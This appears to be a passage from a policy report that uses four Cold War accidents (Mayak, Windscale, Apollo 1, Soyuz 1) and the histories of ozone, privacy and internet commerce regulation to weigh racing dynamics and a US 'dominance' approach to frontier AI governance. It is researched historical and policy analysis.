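Two Cold War contests give some evidence about whether states behave as the racing model predicts. After the United States used nuclear weapons in 1945, the Soviet Union and Britain hurried to build plants to make plutonium for their own weapons. Later, the Soviets and the Americans raced to land people on the Moon. Each contest produced two serious accidents: the Mayak waste explosion and the Windscale reactor fire in autumn 1957, and the Apollo 1 fire and the Soyuz 1 crash in early 1967.

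An accident during a race may have nothing to do with the race. Plutonium production and spaceflight were both new, and new industries have accidents even without a foreign rival. The race is to blame only where people gave up a precaution because of it.

### Mayak, September 1957

The Mayak complex in the southern Urals made plutonium for the first Soviet bombs. Extracting plutonium from reactor fuel leaves a highly radioactive liquid that gives off heat for years. At first the plant discharged its less radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers fished and got their drinking water. It kept the more radioactive waste in water-cooled metal tanks inside concrete vaults.

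On 29 September 1957, tank 14 exploded. *Experience in Eliminating the Consequences of the 1957 Accident* (Batorshin and Mokrov, 2013) gives the plant operator's account. The devices that monitored temperature and water level, which should have provided any warning, failed, and cooling water stopped flowing. The liquid evaporated and left dry nitrate and acetate salts, which ignited by themselves and exploded. Staff had also broken the rules for cooling the tank.

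The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. About 90% of it settled on the plant's grounds. The wind carried the other two million curies up to 300 kilometres, over land where about 270,000 people lived.

Accounts conflict on how many people died. Batorshin and Mokrov report no deaths, and no radiation sickness among workers or residents. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* mentions a CIA file, released in 1977, in which Soviet sources spoke of hundreds killed. In *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (2010), Mira Kosenko, a physician who treated people exposed to Mayak's radiation, also reports no immediate casualties. But she quotes a villager whose ten-month-old daughter died within days and who remembered other small children dying too. Researchers who later followed about 21,000 exposed residents found a raised risk of cancer.

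The clearest evidence that the race affected safety at Mayak is in the foreword to Kosenko's report, by the physician Glen Reeves. He describes "considerable pressure from higher up to accelerate the work" and catch up with the United States. Under this pressure, builders put up laboratories hastily, and managers shortened the time fuel was left to cool before processing, which exposed workers to more radiation.

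However, Reeves's example comes from the plant's early years, and by September 1957 the Soviet Union had had an atomic bomb for eight years. Neither Reeves nor the plant's operator blames a deadline for the broken instruments on tank 14, and poor maintenance would explain them just as well.

The evidence is stronger for what happened after the explosion. Vasilenko, Aladova and colleagues (2019), in *Авария 1957 года* ("The 1957 Accident"), found from the plant's archives that the accident complicated production but did not stop it. About 5,100 people on the site were in the path of the cloud, most of them prisoners or soldiers on building duty. In all, about 38,500 people were exposed in the explosion or worked on the clean-up over the next two years. About 10,500 of them received 25 to 30 roentgens, when the normal limit for a worker was 15 a year.

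Managers also chose to clean a contaminated plutonium plant that was still under construction instead of starting again elsewhere. According to Kosenko, men hacked the plaster off its walls with picks. Most of the radioactivity came from isotopes that largely decay within a few years, so a government in less of a hurry for plutonium could have closed the worst areas and waited.

Secrecy did further harm. When staff measured radiation in the nearest villages, the plant's director did not believe the high readings and asked for new ones. Soldiers left their barracks within ten hours, but the villagers closest to the plant waited 7 to 14 days to be evacuated. By then they had received an average of about 520 millisieverts, roughly 200 times what people get from natural sources in a year. Officials told other villagers to stop drinking from their wells but did not say why. The second round of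 resettlement did not begin until eight months after the explosion, so it is hard to accept Batorshin and Mokrov's description of the evacuation as timely.

The plant restored its cooling and monitoring systems within three months, but engineers in other countries could learn nothing from the accident. The Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in a book in 1979, ten years before his government admitted it, according to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body. According to *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), American nuclear scientists did not believe him and thought a series of minor incidents "embellished by rumor" more likely, but Soviet files later showed that he had been much closer to the truth.

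### Windscale, October 1957

The US Congress ended nuclear cooperation with other countries in 1946. Britain raced to build an atomic bomb, and then a hydrogen bomb, partly in the hope of restoring that cooperation. It also wanted to finish testing the hydrogen bomb before an international ban could stop the tests. The two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for these weapons and later also tritium.

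Engineers cooled the reactors by blowing air through them and up tall chimneys. They had rejected the American method of water cooling partly for safety, because such a reactor could run out of control if it lost its water, and Britain had few remote places to put one. However, the air blown through the reactors would feed any fire.

A second problem was the graphite blocks that slowed the reactor's neutrons. Neutrons knock atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy that can escape suddenly as heat. Operators periodically released this "Wigner energy" by warming the graphite. On 8 October 1957, during one of these releases, they thought the graphite was cooling too early and heated it a second time. The temperature sensors were placed for normal operation, away from the parts that got hottest during a release. Two days later staff found fuel burning, and carbon dioxide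 failed to put the fire out. On 11 October they pumped in water, which could have caused an explosion, and the fire went out after they also shut off the air.

The physicist John Cockcroft had foreseen part of the danger and insisted on filters at the top of the chimneys when construction was well advanced. Colleagues called them "Cockcroft's folly". During the fire, they caught much of the radioactive dust but little of the iodine gas. The first official estimate put the release of radioactive iodine at 20,000 curies, and later estimates are higher. The authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland for several weeks. Nobody died in the fire. In the 1980s a government estimate put the eventual deaths at about 100, but studies since then have not found the expected rise in cancer.

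Sir William Penney, who had led the design of the British bomb, completed the official inquiry before the end of October. His committee concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too fast. It also found that they lacked suitable instruments and a proper operating manual, and that the organization responsible for the reactors was too weak for its task.

The committee could not determine what had caught fire first. It suspected a uranium fuel cartridge but could not rule out one of the lithium cartridges used to make tritium. The answer affects how far the arms race contributed to the fire, because any plutonium reactor contains uranium, but engineers had added the lithium, in an alloy that burns easily, for the hydrogen bomb.

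Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, told Parliament on 8 November that he was anxious to give "the fullest possible information". According to Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, he published "a less technical version" of Penney's report. He feared that the full text would damage his talks with Washington. The following July, the two governments signed an agreement to share nuclear weapons information. When the MP Frank Dobson asked for the full report in 1986, the minister replied by referring to the papers the government had already published (Hansard, 1986). The full report came out in 1988.

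Britain never restarted either Windscale reactor. In 1959 Parliament required private companies to obtain a licence before running a reactor, though it exempted the state authority that had run Windscale.

The urgency of the weapons programme probably contributed to the Windscale fire, because it gave a new kind of reactor extra work while a small staff was still learning how graphite behaves. Immature engineering was the larger cause. The operators misread instruments that were in the wrong place, during a procedure that nobody fully understood, but they did not knowingly skip a check to save time. The link between the arms race and the concealment is much firmer, although Macmillan was hiding the report's criticisms from the United States, an ally, and not from the Soviet Union.

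### Apollo 1, January 1967

The deadline for the American Moon landing came directly from the space race. In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President John F. Kennedy promised a landing before the end of the decade.

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died when their capsule caught fire on the launch pad during a countdown rehearsal. The rocket held no fuel, but the capsule was full of pure oxygen. NASA used pure oxygen in flight because the equipment was lighter and simpler than a system for mixing gases. In space, the pressure in the capsule was about a third of normal air pressure. On the ground it was 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal, and many everyday materials burn violently in pure oxygen at that pressure.

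The Apollo 204 Review Board, which NASA set up after the fire, published its conclusions that April. NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* contains eleven findings. The fire probably began with an electrical arc near the floor, although the board never identified a single source. The capsule held a lot of combustible material close to wiring. The fire raised the pressure inside, which held the inner hatch shut, so the crew could not get out. They soon lost consciousness and died from breathing toxic gases.

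Some people had warned of problems. North American Aviation, the company that built the capsule, had at first proposed filling it with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. Samuel Phillips, NASA's director of the Apollo programme, had complained in 1965 about the company's late and poor-quality work. In the autumn of 1966, an executive at General Electric, another contractor, wrote to NASA about the risk of fire in the capsule.

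The board also found many signs of haste. When North American delivered the capsule, it had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders, and 623 more followed after delivery. At 5:30 on the evening before the test, staff received 209 pages of revisions to the procedure. The board judged that these revisions had not contributed to the accident but had come too late for people to learn the procedure properly.

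None of the board's eleven findings mentions Kennedy's deadline or the Soviet programme. Their absence is weak evidence that neither mattered, since most of the board's members worked for NASA. Reporters complained about the board's makeup at the time, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft.

A better argument against blaming the race is that nobody thought the test was dangerous. NASA had run earlier capsules on pure oxygen without a fire. *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, reports that the site's safety office saw the test's classification as the key to the whole inquiry. Because NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, the site left out the procedures a hazardous test required. The board found that fire, rescue and medical teams were not present. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) confirms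 that the contractor also missed the danger.

In the racing model, a team knows how much safety it is giving up, but NASA's managers gave up a great deal without knowing it. The deadline may have made this mistake more likely, because a hurried organization has less time to ask whether a familiar procedure is safe. But pure oxygen would have been attractive on any schedule because it saved weight.

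NASA then flew no astronauts for more than 20 months. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *NASA Response to Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* (1968), the agency reviewed the whole programme and its management as well as each deficiency the board had listed. Engineers replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards in seconds, removed flammable materials and filled the cabin on the launch pad with 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen. Apollo 7 carried the next crew in October 1968, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline.

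NASA still took risks to win. In August 1968 its managers began planning to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December. The lunar lander was late, and US intelligence had suggested that the Soviets might soon send a crew around the Moon. Apollo 8 would be only the third flight of the Saturn V rocket, and on the second, that April, two engines had shut down early. NASA tested its repairs on the ground and went ahead with the flight, which succeeded.

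### Soyuz 1, April 1967

General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, said in a radio interview in March 1967 that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviets were in no such hurry. The next month, on 24 April, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in Soyuz 1.

The Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut for two years, while NASA had completed ten flights of its two-person Gemini capsule. The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, which draws on diaries, memoirs and recordings of Komarov's radio traffic, reports that the new Soyuz capsule had by then failed three uncrewed tests. In the first, the ship failed to orient itself for re-entry and was lost. The second destroyed the launch pad. In the third, the capsule came down with a hole in its heat shield, and recovery teams found it at the bottom of a lake.

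In the early years of the space race, the Soviets had flown each new ship successfully without a crew before putting anyone in it. This time the designers went straight to an ambitious crewed flight. The plan was for a second Soyuz to take off a day after Komarov's and dock with it, and for two cosmonauts to cross from one ship to the other. According to The Space Review, technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships nine days before the launch. The next day, Kamanin wrote in his diary that he lacked his usual confidence, but he saw no good enough reason to object.

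Soon after launch, one of the two solar panels on Komarov's ship failed to open, and other faults left him short of power and struggling to point it. Controllers cancelled the second launch. Komarov lined the capsule up by hand, using a technique he had never trained for, and brought it out of orbit correctly. But the main parachute did not come out. The reserve parachute tangled with the small braking parachute, which was still attached, and the capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour.

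The official inquiry, as The Space Review describes it, blamed the parachute container. The difference between the cabin's normal pressure and the thin air outside squeezed the container until it gripped the parachute. Four drop tests had not revealed the fault. Neither had the three uncrewed ships, because two never reached the point of opening a parachute and the hole in the third let the pressure even out. Boris Chertok, a senior designer, later published a second explanation, that factory workers had baked the capsule's heat shield without covering the parachute containers, which left their inner walls rough and sticky. Some of those workers denied it. On either explanation, the second ship had the same defect, so its crew of three would probably have died too if it had flown.

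#### Stories about Komarov's death

Secrecy allowed people to invent stories about what happened. The Soviet press agency announced Komarov's death after 12 hours of silence and blamed twisted parachute cords. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the details stayed largely secret for decades.

In his last exchanges before the radio blackout, transcribed by The Space Review, Komarov told ground control that he felt excellent and that everything was in order. The recordings do not support any part of the best-known story, in which American listening posts in Turkey heard him "crying in rage" at the engineers as he fell, after a tearful call with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. It is very unlikely that anyone heard him during the fall, because the antennas for his main radio were on the parachute lines and nobody was in range of his other antenna.

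Astronomy's *April 23, 1967* (2026) also warns that hearsay surrounds the flight, and mentions *Starman*, a biography of Yuri Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony. That book is the source of another popular story, in which engineers listed 203 faults in a memo that a friendly KGB officer tried to pass to the leadership. The 101 anomalies are serious even without the memo, and they have better support because they come from the diary of Vasily Mishin, who ran the design bureau.

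#### How far the race was to blame

At least three officials objected to the launch at various stages, but the majority outvoted them. One, Ivan Prudnikov, thought the improved heat shield needed more testing, but none of the three suspected the parachute.

Mishin denied in 1990 that pressure from above had led his deputies into mistakes. He said no supervisor would have approved the flight without being certain that his own system worked. Most of the engineers did recommend a crewed flight, but they worked in an organization that discouraged dissent, and they were advising leaders who wanted a success in time for May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Domestic politics made the anniversaries important, and the space race added the wish to overtake the Americans after Gemini.

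Of the four accidents, this one has the clearest link to a foreign rival. The designers knew the rule about uncrewed flights and broke it. If they had followed it, an intact capsule would have come down under the faulty parachute system with nobody inside. The objectors were worried about the wrong part, but a full test flight is meant to find faults that nobody has thought of.

After the crash, engineers made the parachute container larger and conical, polished its inner walls, and added an automatic system to cut away the braking parachute. The ministry dismissed Fyodor Tkachev, the chief parachute designer, although Chertok's account would clear him. No cosmonaut flew again until October 1968.

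Soviet officials were then more careful. In the autumn of 1968 they were testing Zond, a version of Soyuz designed to carry two people around the Moon. One uncrewed Zond made the trip in September, but the next, in November, lost cabin pressure and crashed on landing. By then NASA had announced that Apollo 8 would fly in December. The officials kept their cosmonauts on the ground and let the Americans get there first. In the racing model, a follower who can still win by cutting safety does so, but 19 months after Komarov's death the Soviet programme did not.

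### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

The two governments had already shown they could limit some dangers together while competing. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963, their diplomats signed an agreement in Geneva to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It carried typed messages, which gave each side time to translate and think. The line did not limit any weapon or require any inspection, and it put neither side at a disadvantage. The US–China incident channel of 2026 follows the same idea.

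On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout from tests had been turning up in milk and in children's teeth around the world, so all three governments needed to protect their citizens from it, regardless of who was ahead in the arms race.

The treaty did not ban underground tests. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union for those, but the two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow. Each could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, without inspections. Both kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more than half of all its nuclear tests after the treaty. France and China refused to sign.

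The treaty therefore removed a shared harm and did little to slow the arms race, which is probably why the rivals could agree to it. The three powers had stopped all tests in late 1958 without a treaty, but this broader halt failed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

Neither agreement covered accidents inside a country's own plants. The Soviet government signed both and kept the Mayak accident secret for another 26 years. Governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents only in 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor explosion spread fallout across Europe. The Outer Space Treaty required states to report dangers to astronauts that they discovered in space, but did not require them to disclose faults in their own spacecraft.

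### When racing weakened safety

Racing did the most harm where the people in danger could neither slow the programme nor complain. A government facing a rival has a reason to protect whatever it needs to win, and much less reason to protect anyone else. At Mayak, those in danger were soldiers, prisoners and villagers, and their exposure to radiation did not reduce plutonium output. Apollo was different because NASA could not reach the Moon in a capsule that killed its crew. The Review Board made this its guiding principle, calling reliability "a requirement common to both safety and mission success".

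Openness helped more after an accident than before one. Congress and the press watched NASA closely in 1966, but neither stopped the test that killed three astronauts. Because the deaths were public, NASA had to explain what it had changed before it could expect more money. Mayak's managers faced no similar pressure and kept working. Macmillan avoided much of it by withholding Penney's report.

A lead probably made the American pause easier, as in the racing model. Gemini had put NASA ahead by the end of 1966, and the Soyuz crash three months after the fire removed much of the fear that the Soviets would overtake it during the delay. But a lead cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviets were behind and also stopped crewed flights for 18 months. Both governments had reason to pause after seeing how much another failure would hurt them.

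Safety also depended on whether anyone could enforce a rule when it threatened a deadline. Soviet designers had a good rule about uncrewed flights, but a majority vote set it aside. The same weakness can appear without a foreign competitor. In January 1986, when NASA was no longer racing anyone to the Moon, engineers warned that cold weather could stop the seals on the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets from working. Managers who wanted to keep to the schedule overruled them, and seven people died.

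The four accidents cannot show how often racing programmes cut corners without an accident, or how many accidents slower programmes would have had. They suggest that slowing down helps with some dangers much more than others. The Soviet designers needed only a few more months and another test flight. NASA could have waited a year and still filled the capsule with pure oxygen, unless someone had used the time to examine the fire risk.

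## Ozone, privacy and internet commerce: did rules at home bring influence abroad?

The dominance policy assumes that a country with a large enough industry can shape other countries' rules without having many of its own. The United States has previously sought influence abroad both with and without rules at home. It restricted ozone-destroying chemicals at home and then led the negotiations for a treaty on them. It never passed a general federal privacy law, and much of the world followed Europe instead. On internet commerce, it argued for as little regulation as possible, and most governments accepted that approach for more than twenty years.

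### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. On 17 March 1978 three US agencies banned CFC propellants in most sprays. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays that October, and spray makers had to stop using them two months later. Some inhalers and other essential products were exempt.

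The ban covered a large share of CFC use but cost fairly little. Sprays made up more than half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s, and the ban cut the amount used in sprays by about 95%, according to a rule in the Federal Register (1993). But spray makers already had alternatives. CPSC, the consumer safety regulator, estimated in 1977 that the ban would affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion cans sold each year, and most of the others used different propellants.

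After the ban, American CFC producers depended on sales for refrigeration, foam and solvents, where CFCs had no ready substitute. In April 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced plans to freeze all CFC production at 1979 levels, as NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records. Producers and their customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the plan, and Ronald Reagan's administration dropped it.

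For several years the 1978 ban brought the United States little influence. In the early 1980s it joined Canada and the Nordic countries in proposing a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, which would have cost the United States nothing more. The European Community, whose companies still sold CFCs for sprays, rejected the proposal. It proposed a cap on production capacity instead, which suited its companies because they had capacity to spare. The Vienna Convention of 1985, the first ozone treaty, contained no limits.

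The prospect of new American rules changed what American companies wanted. After a lawsuit by an environmental group, the EPA had to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. Companies feared rules that would bind them but not their foreign competitors. In September 1986 the alliance that had formed to fight regulation came out in favour of international limits. DuPont, the world's largest producer, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Members of Congress also proposed restricting imports from countries that did not control CFCs.

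American negotiators then asked for eventual cuts of up to 95% and settled for 50%. The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). They promised to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to 50% of 1986 levels by 1998. The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did.

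The discovery of the ozone hole is the main rival explanation. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and the alarm might have produced some treaty without an American ban. But scientists had not yet established the cause of the hole when the negotiators signed. The alarm also affected everyone, so it does not explain why American companies changed sides before European ones, whereas the American companies' exposure to further rules at home does.

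The size of the American market also mattered. Sweden had banned CFC sprays in January 1978, two months before the United States, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018). But losing Swedish customers would have done little harm to any foreign producer.

Frontier AI resembles the CFC industry in that a small number of companies could come to prefer a common rule to one that binds only them. The differences are less encouraging. Governments could measure CFC production in tonnes, and DuPont could hope to profit from substitutes, but a developer that gives up a dangerous model has no equivalent product to sell. No government in 1987 thought that leading the world in CFCs would bring military power. Reagan disliked regulation but left the 1978 ban in place, which gave his negotiators something to build on, whereas Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty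 on his first day.

### Privacy

A 1995 European Union directive banned companies from sending personal data to countries without "adequate" privacy protection. American officials did not plan a similar law. In *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997), the Clinton White House promised talks to ensure that the European criteria were "sufficiently flexible to accommodate our approach", which relied on companies to regulate themselves. It said it would reconsider this approach if companies failed to protect privacy. Congress passed a law on children's data in 1998 but has never passed a general privacy law.

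The talks succeeded at first. In 2000, the United States persuaded the European Commission to accept the Safe Harbor agreement in place of a privacy law. An American company could receive European data if it publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission, an existing consumer agency, could act against companies that broke the promise.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the government could read it. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015. The Court held that protection abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU, and that the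 Commission had never established that American law met this test. Safe Harbor let national security override its privacy principles, and Europeans had no way to challenge the surveillance in court.

The two sides replaced Safe Harbor in 2016 with the Privacy Shield, which added written American assurances about surveillance and a State Department ombudsperson to handle complaints. The Court struck this down as well in July 2020. It found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

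The Court objected to American surveillance and the lack of legal remedies, so a federal privacy law on how companies use data would probably not have saved either agreement. The cases do show how fragile a diluted standard can be, since American officials had persuaded the Commission but could not negotiate with a court. In 2022 Biden signed an order that limited surveillance and set up a body to review complaints from Europeans. The Commission approved a third agreement on that basis in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. European law had changed American intelligence rules, although a president can revoke the order.

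#### How European rules spread

Many other countries passed privacy laws in the meantime. Greenleaf, in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counted 172 by March 2025 and found that the pace had risen from a long-run average of 3.3 new countries a year to 5.4 since 2020. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, reached a lower total. Neither figure shows how many countries copied EU law. Greenleaf's list includes EU members themselves and begins with Sweden's 1973 law, which predates any European directive. The United States still has no general federal law, but 24 states have passed comprehensive ones, according to *International U.S. Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know*.

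The best-known explanation for Europe's reach comes from the law professor Anu Bradford, who argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can spread its rules without international institutions or other governments' cooperation. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford described two stages. Companies choose to follow EU rules everywhere (the de facto effect), and foreign governments then write similar rules into their own law (the de jure effect), sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for them.

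Bradford sets five conditions, and a jurisdiction must meet all of them. The last column of the table shows how they apply to a possible US federal rule on frontier AI.

| Condition | What it means | EU privacy law | A US rule on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | Companies cannot afford to leave | Meets it | Would meet it |
| Regulatory capacity | Skilled agencies can enforce the rules | Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of global revenue | Partly: CAISI can test models but cannot demand access |
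| Will to set strict rules | Politicians choose to use that capacity | Meets it | Missing from current federal law |
| Inelastic targets | What the rule covers cannot move abroad to escape it | European consumers stay in Europe | Would meet it for sales to Americans, less so for training |
| Non-divisibility | Separate versions for each market cost too much or do not work | Hard to separate one region's data systems from the rest | Likely for tests of a model, less so for features a company can switch off by country |

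The United States has long met the first two conditions. According to Bradford, it has been unwilling to regulate since the early 1990s, though she saw signs of a change by 2021. The CFC ban came earlier, when American politicians were more willing to set strict rules. Of the five conditions, the dominance policy most directly removes political will.

Critics dispute how voluntary the spread of European rules has been. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that the EU imposes its rules through conditions on market access, with no democratic say for the people affected. CEPA, another Washington think tank, says many countries adopt similar rules because they share Europe's concerns, and many because they want data to keep flowing from Europe. The second motive supports part of ITIF's criticism, because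 the ban on sending data to countries without adequate protection gives their governments a direct reason to legislate. This goes beyond a company's decision to save money by using one standard.

The privacy case counts against the dominance plan's claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. American companies ran the world's most popular search engine, social network and smartphone systems, yet Europe wrote the privacy rules they had to follow. Because it had no federal privacy law, the United States lost the chance to write those rules, but the same companies kept growing, with no obvious loss of market share.

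Europe may find it harder to repeat this with AI. A privacy law can protect Europeans even if other countries ignore it, but an AI law cannot protect them from an accident with a model trained and used elsewhere. Developers can also release a new model in Europe months late, or not at all. The EU AI Act will show how similar the two cases are. Europe's commitment to strict rules could also change. IAPP's *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory* reports that the Commission has proposed significant reforms to the EU's main privacy law.

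### Internet commerce

The 1997 framework was much more successful on trade than on privacy. Officials from 18 agencies worked on it under Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to President Bill Clinton. According to the law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding's *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), Magaziner described the framework as a government commitment not to act. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Under the framework, governments were to step in only where necessary, with simple and predictable rules on matters such as contracts, fraud and copyright.

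The framework also aimed to prevent foreign regulation. It called "preempting these harmful actions before they take root" a strong motivation for the strategy. The United States would ask the World Trade Organization (WTO) to declare the internet tariff-free before governments introduced tariffs and anyone had an interest in keeping them.

In May 1998, less than a year later, WTO members agreed to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that this was easy to accept because few products were traded online, so the promise cost governments little. Members also never defined "electronic transmissions". Some developing countries later argued that when a film is sent online, the promise covered only the signal that carries it, while the United States and others said it covered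 the film too.

WTO members could not bring a case against one another for breaking the promise, known as the moratorium. They had to renew it about every two years, and it lapsed briefly after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003. Even so, no member ever charged such a duty. Indonesia came closest when it created a tariff category for digital goods, but it set the rate at zero. Jose thinks the moratorium deterred governments somewhat but that practical problems probably deterred them more. A customs officer would have to decide when a download crosses a border, where it came from and what it is worth. The United States therefore succeeded partly because it asked governments not to do something they would have found very difficult.

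#### The end of the moratorium

As digital trade grew, the promise cost governments more revenue. Those that had once taxed imported books and discs collected nothing on downloads, and some wanted duties to protect their own new technology companies. In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block renewal. Members then agreed on an expiry date, and in 2024 they set a final deadline of 31 March 2026.

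The moratorium ended that month at a WTO conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The United States had first asked for a permanent ban and then offered an extension to the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed these two countries for blocking a deal that 164 members supported. *WTO MC14*, in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, instead blamed the American refusal to accept a short extension. Both accounts can be right, because either side could have had a moratorium by accepting the other's terms, and WTO rules let any member prevent a consensus.

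In May, Türkiye dropped its objection to a temporary extension, but members still did not agree. Washington withdrew its offer and instead launched a pledge among willing countries, according to USTR's *WTO General Council Meeting* (2026). Jose counts 23 participants that month, while Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses* mentions 19. Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026) lists Britain, Japan and Mexico as signing alongside the United States. The WTO's General Council took no decision on the moratorium when it met again in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

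The tariff-free internet that the United States proposed in 1997 now has its widest support in a pact that the United States has not joined. In March 2026, 67 WTO members announced a way to put this pact, the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, into effect among themselves. The agreement includes a permanent ban on duties. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that American officials insisted in July that this was not a WTO agreement, while China and Singapore defended it. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October American officials criticized the WTO's director-general for agreeing to hold the agreement's official documents, and the EU defended her.

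#### Liability clauses

American internet policy also spread through trade agreements. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most liability for what their users post. The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, and a US digital trade agreement with Japan both contain a clause that mirrors it. In *Exporting the First Amendment Through Trade*, Liu (2022) traces the clause through both agreements and argues against making it a global norm, because countries balance free speech against other interests differently.

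The clause, as published in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, forbids each country to treat a platform as the author of its users' content when deciding who is liable for harm. Another article in the same chapter affects AI more directly by forbidding each country to demand access to a program's source code, or to algorithms in that code, as a condition of the program's sale. Regulators may still demand access for a specific investigation or inspection. Canada could therefore examine an American company's code after an accident but would have trouble requiring every developer to hand over its code before a sale. It is unclear whether a model's weights, which are numbers and not written code, count as source code or algorithms.

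The liability clause has had less effect than its wording suggests. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, found Canada's approach to platform liability incompatible with the clause and recommended legislation to clarify how the clause applies. In October 2026 Mexico issued a decree that places duties on digital platforms but carries no penalties. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* treats the decree as relevant to the clause and reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum said a law with sanctions would follow if platforms did not comply.

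The agreement is also less secure. At its joint review on 1 July 2026, the United States declined to extend it in its current form. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* explains that the agreement remains fully in force, with a review every year, but will expire in July 2036 unless all three countries agree to extend it. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) calls for the three countries to strengthen the digital chapter during the review process.

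Internet commerce is the best precedent for the dominance policy, because a government that favoured light regulation did shape world practice. But it mostly asked other countries for restraint, such as a promise not to charge a duty, which they could keep without hiring inspectors. Rules on AI risk require tests, audits and accident reports, which somebody has to design and check. The first Trump administration also had a statute to copy when it negotiated the liability clauses. That statute, Section 230, restrained courts, but it was still a law and had survived Congress. The dominance policy's model for foreign governments is a set of executive orders, which the next president can cancel.

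### Which kinds of influence survive without domestic rules

Governments in these cases gained influence in three ways: by setting an example, by controlling access to a market, and by refusing or diluting others' rules. Giving up domestic rules badly weakens a government's ability to set an example and removes some of its power over market access, but barely affects its ability to refuse or dilute others' rules.

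A country that adopts a rule first can set an example by showing that the rule works, and its companies gain a reason to want their competitors bound by the same rule. Without a rule at home, it gives other countries nothing new to copy, though they may keep following its older examples. Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries, in January 2017. The other members went ahead with a version that kept most of its provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). Provisions the United States had helped draft survived its withdrawal, but it lost its vote on later changes. In AI, state laws can still provide an American example unless the federal government preempts them.

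Europe's influence over privacy abroad depends on a rule that every company selling in Europe must follow, so it would disappear if Europe repealed the rule. A government can also threaten to close its market to win unrelated concessions, which requires no rule at home. Jose cites an analysis of recent US tariff deals with nine trading partners, which found that Washington threatened higher tariffs on other goods to seek promises on digital taxes, data flows and customs duties. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* explains that Bradford distinguishes such coercion from the spread of rules through markets.

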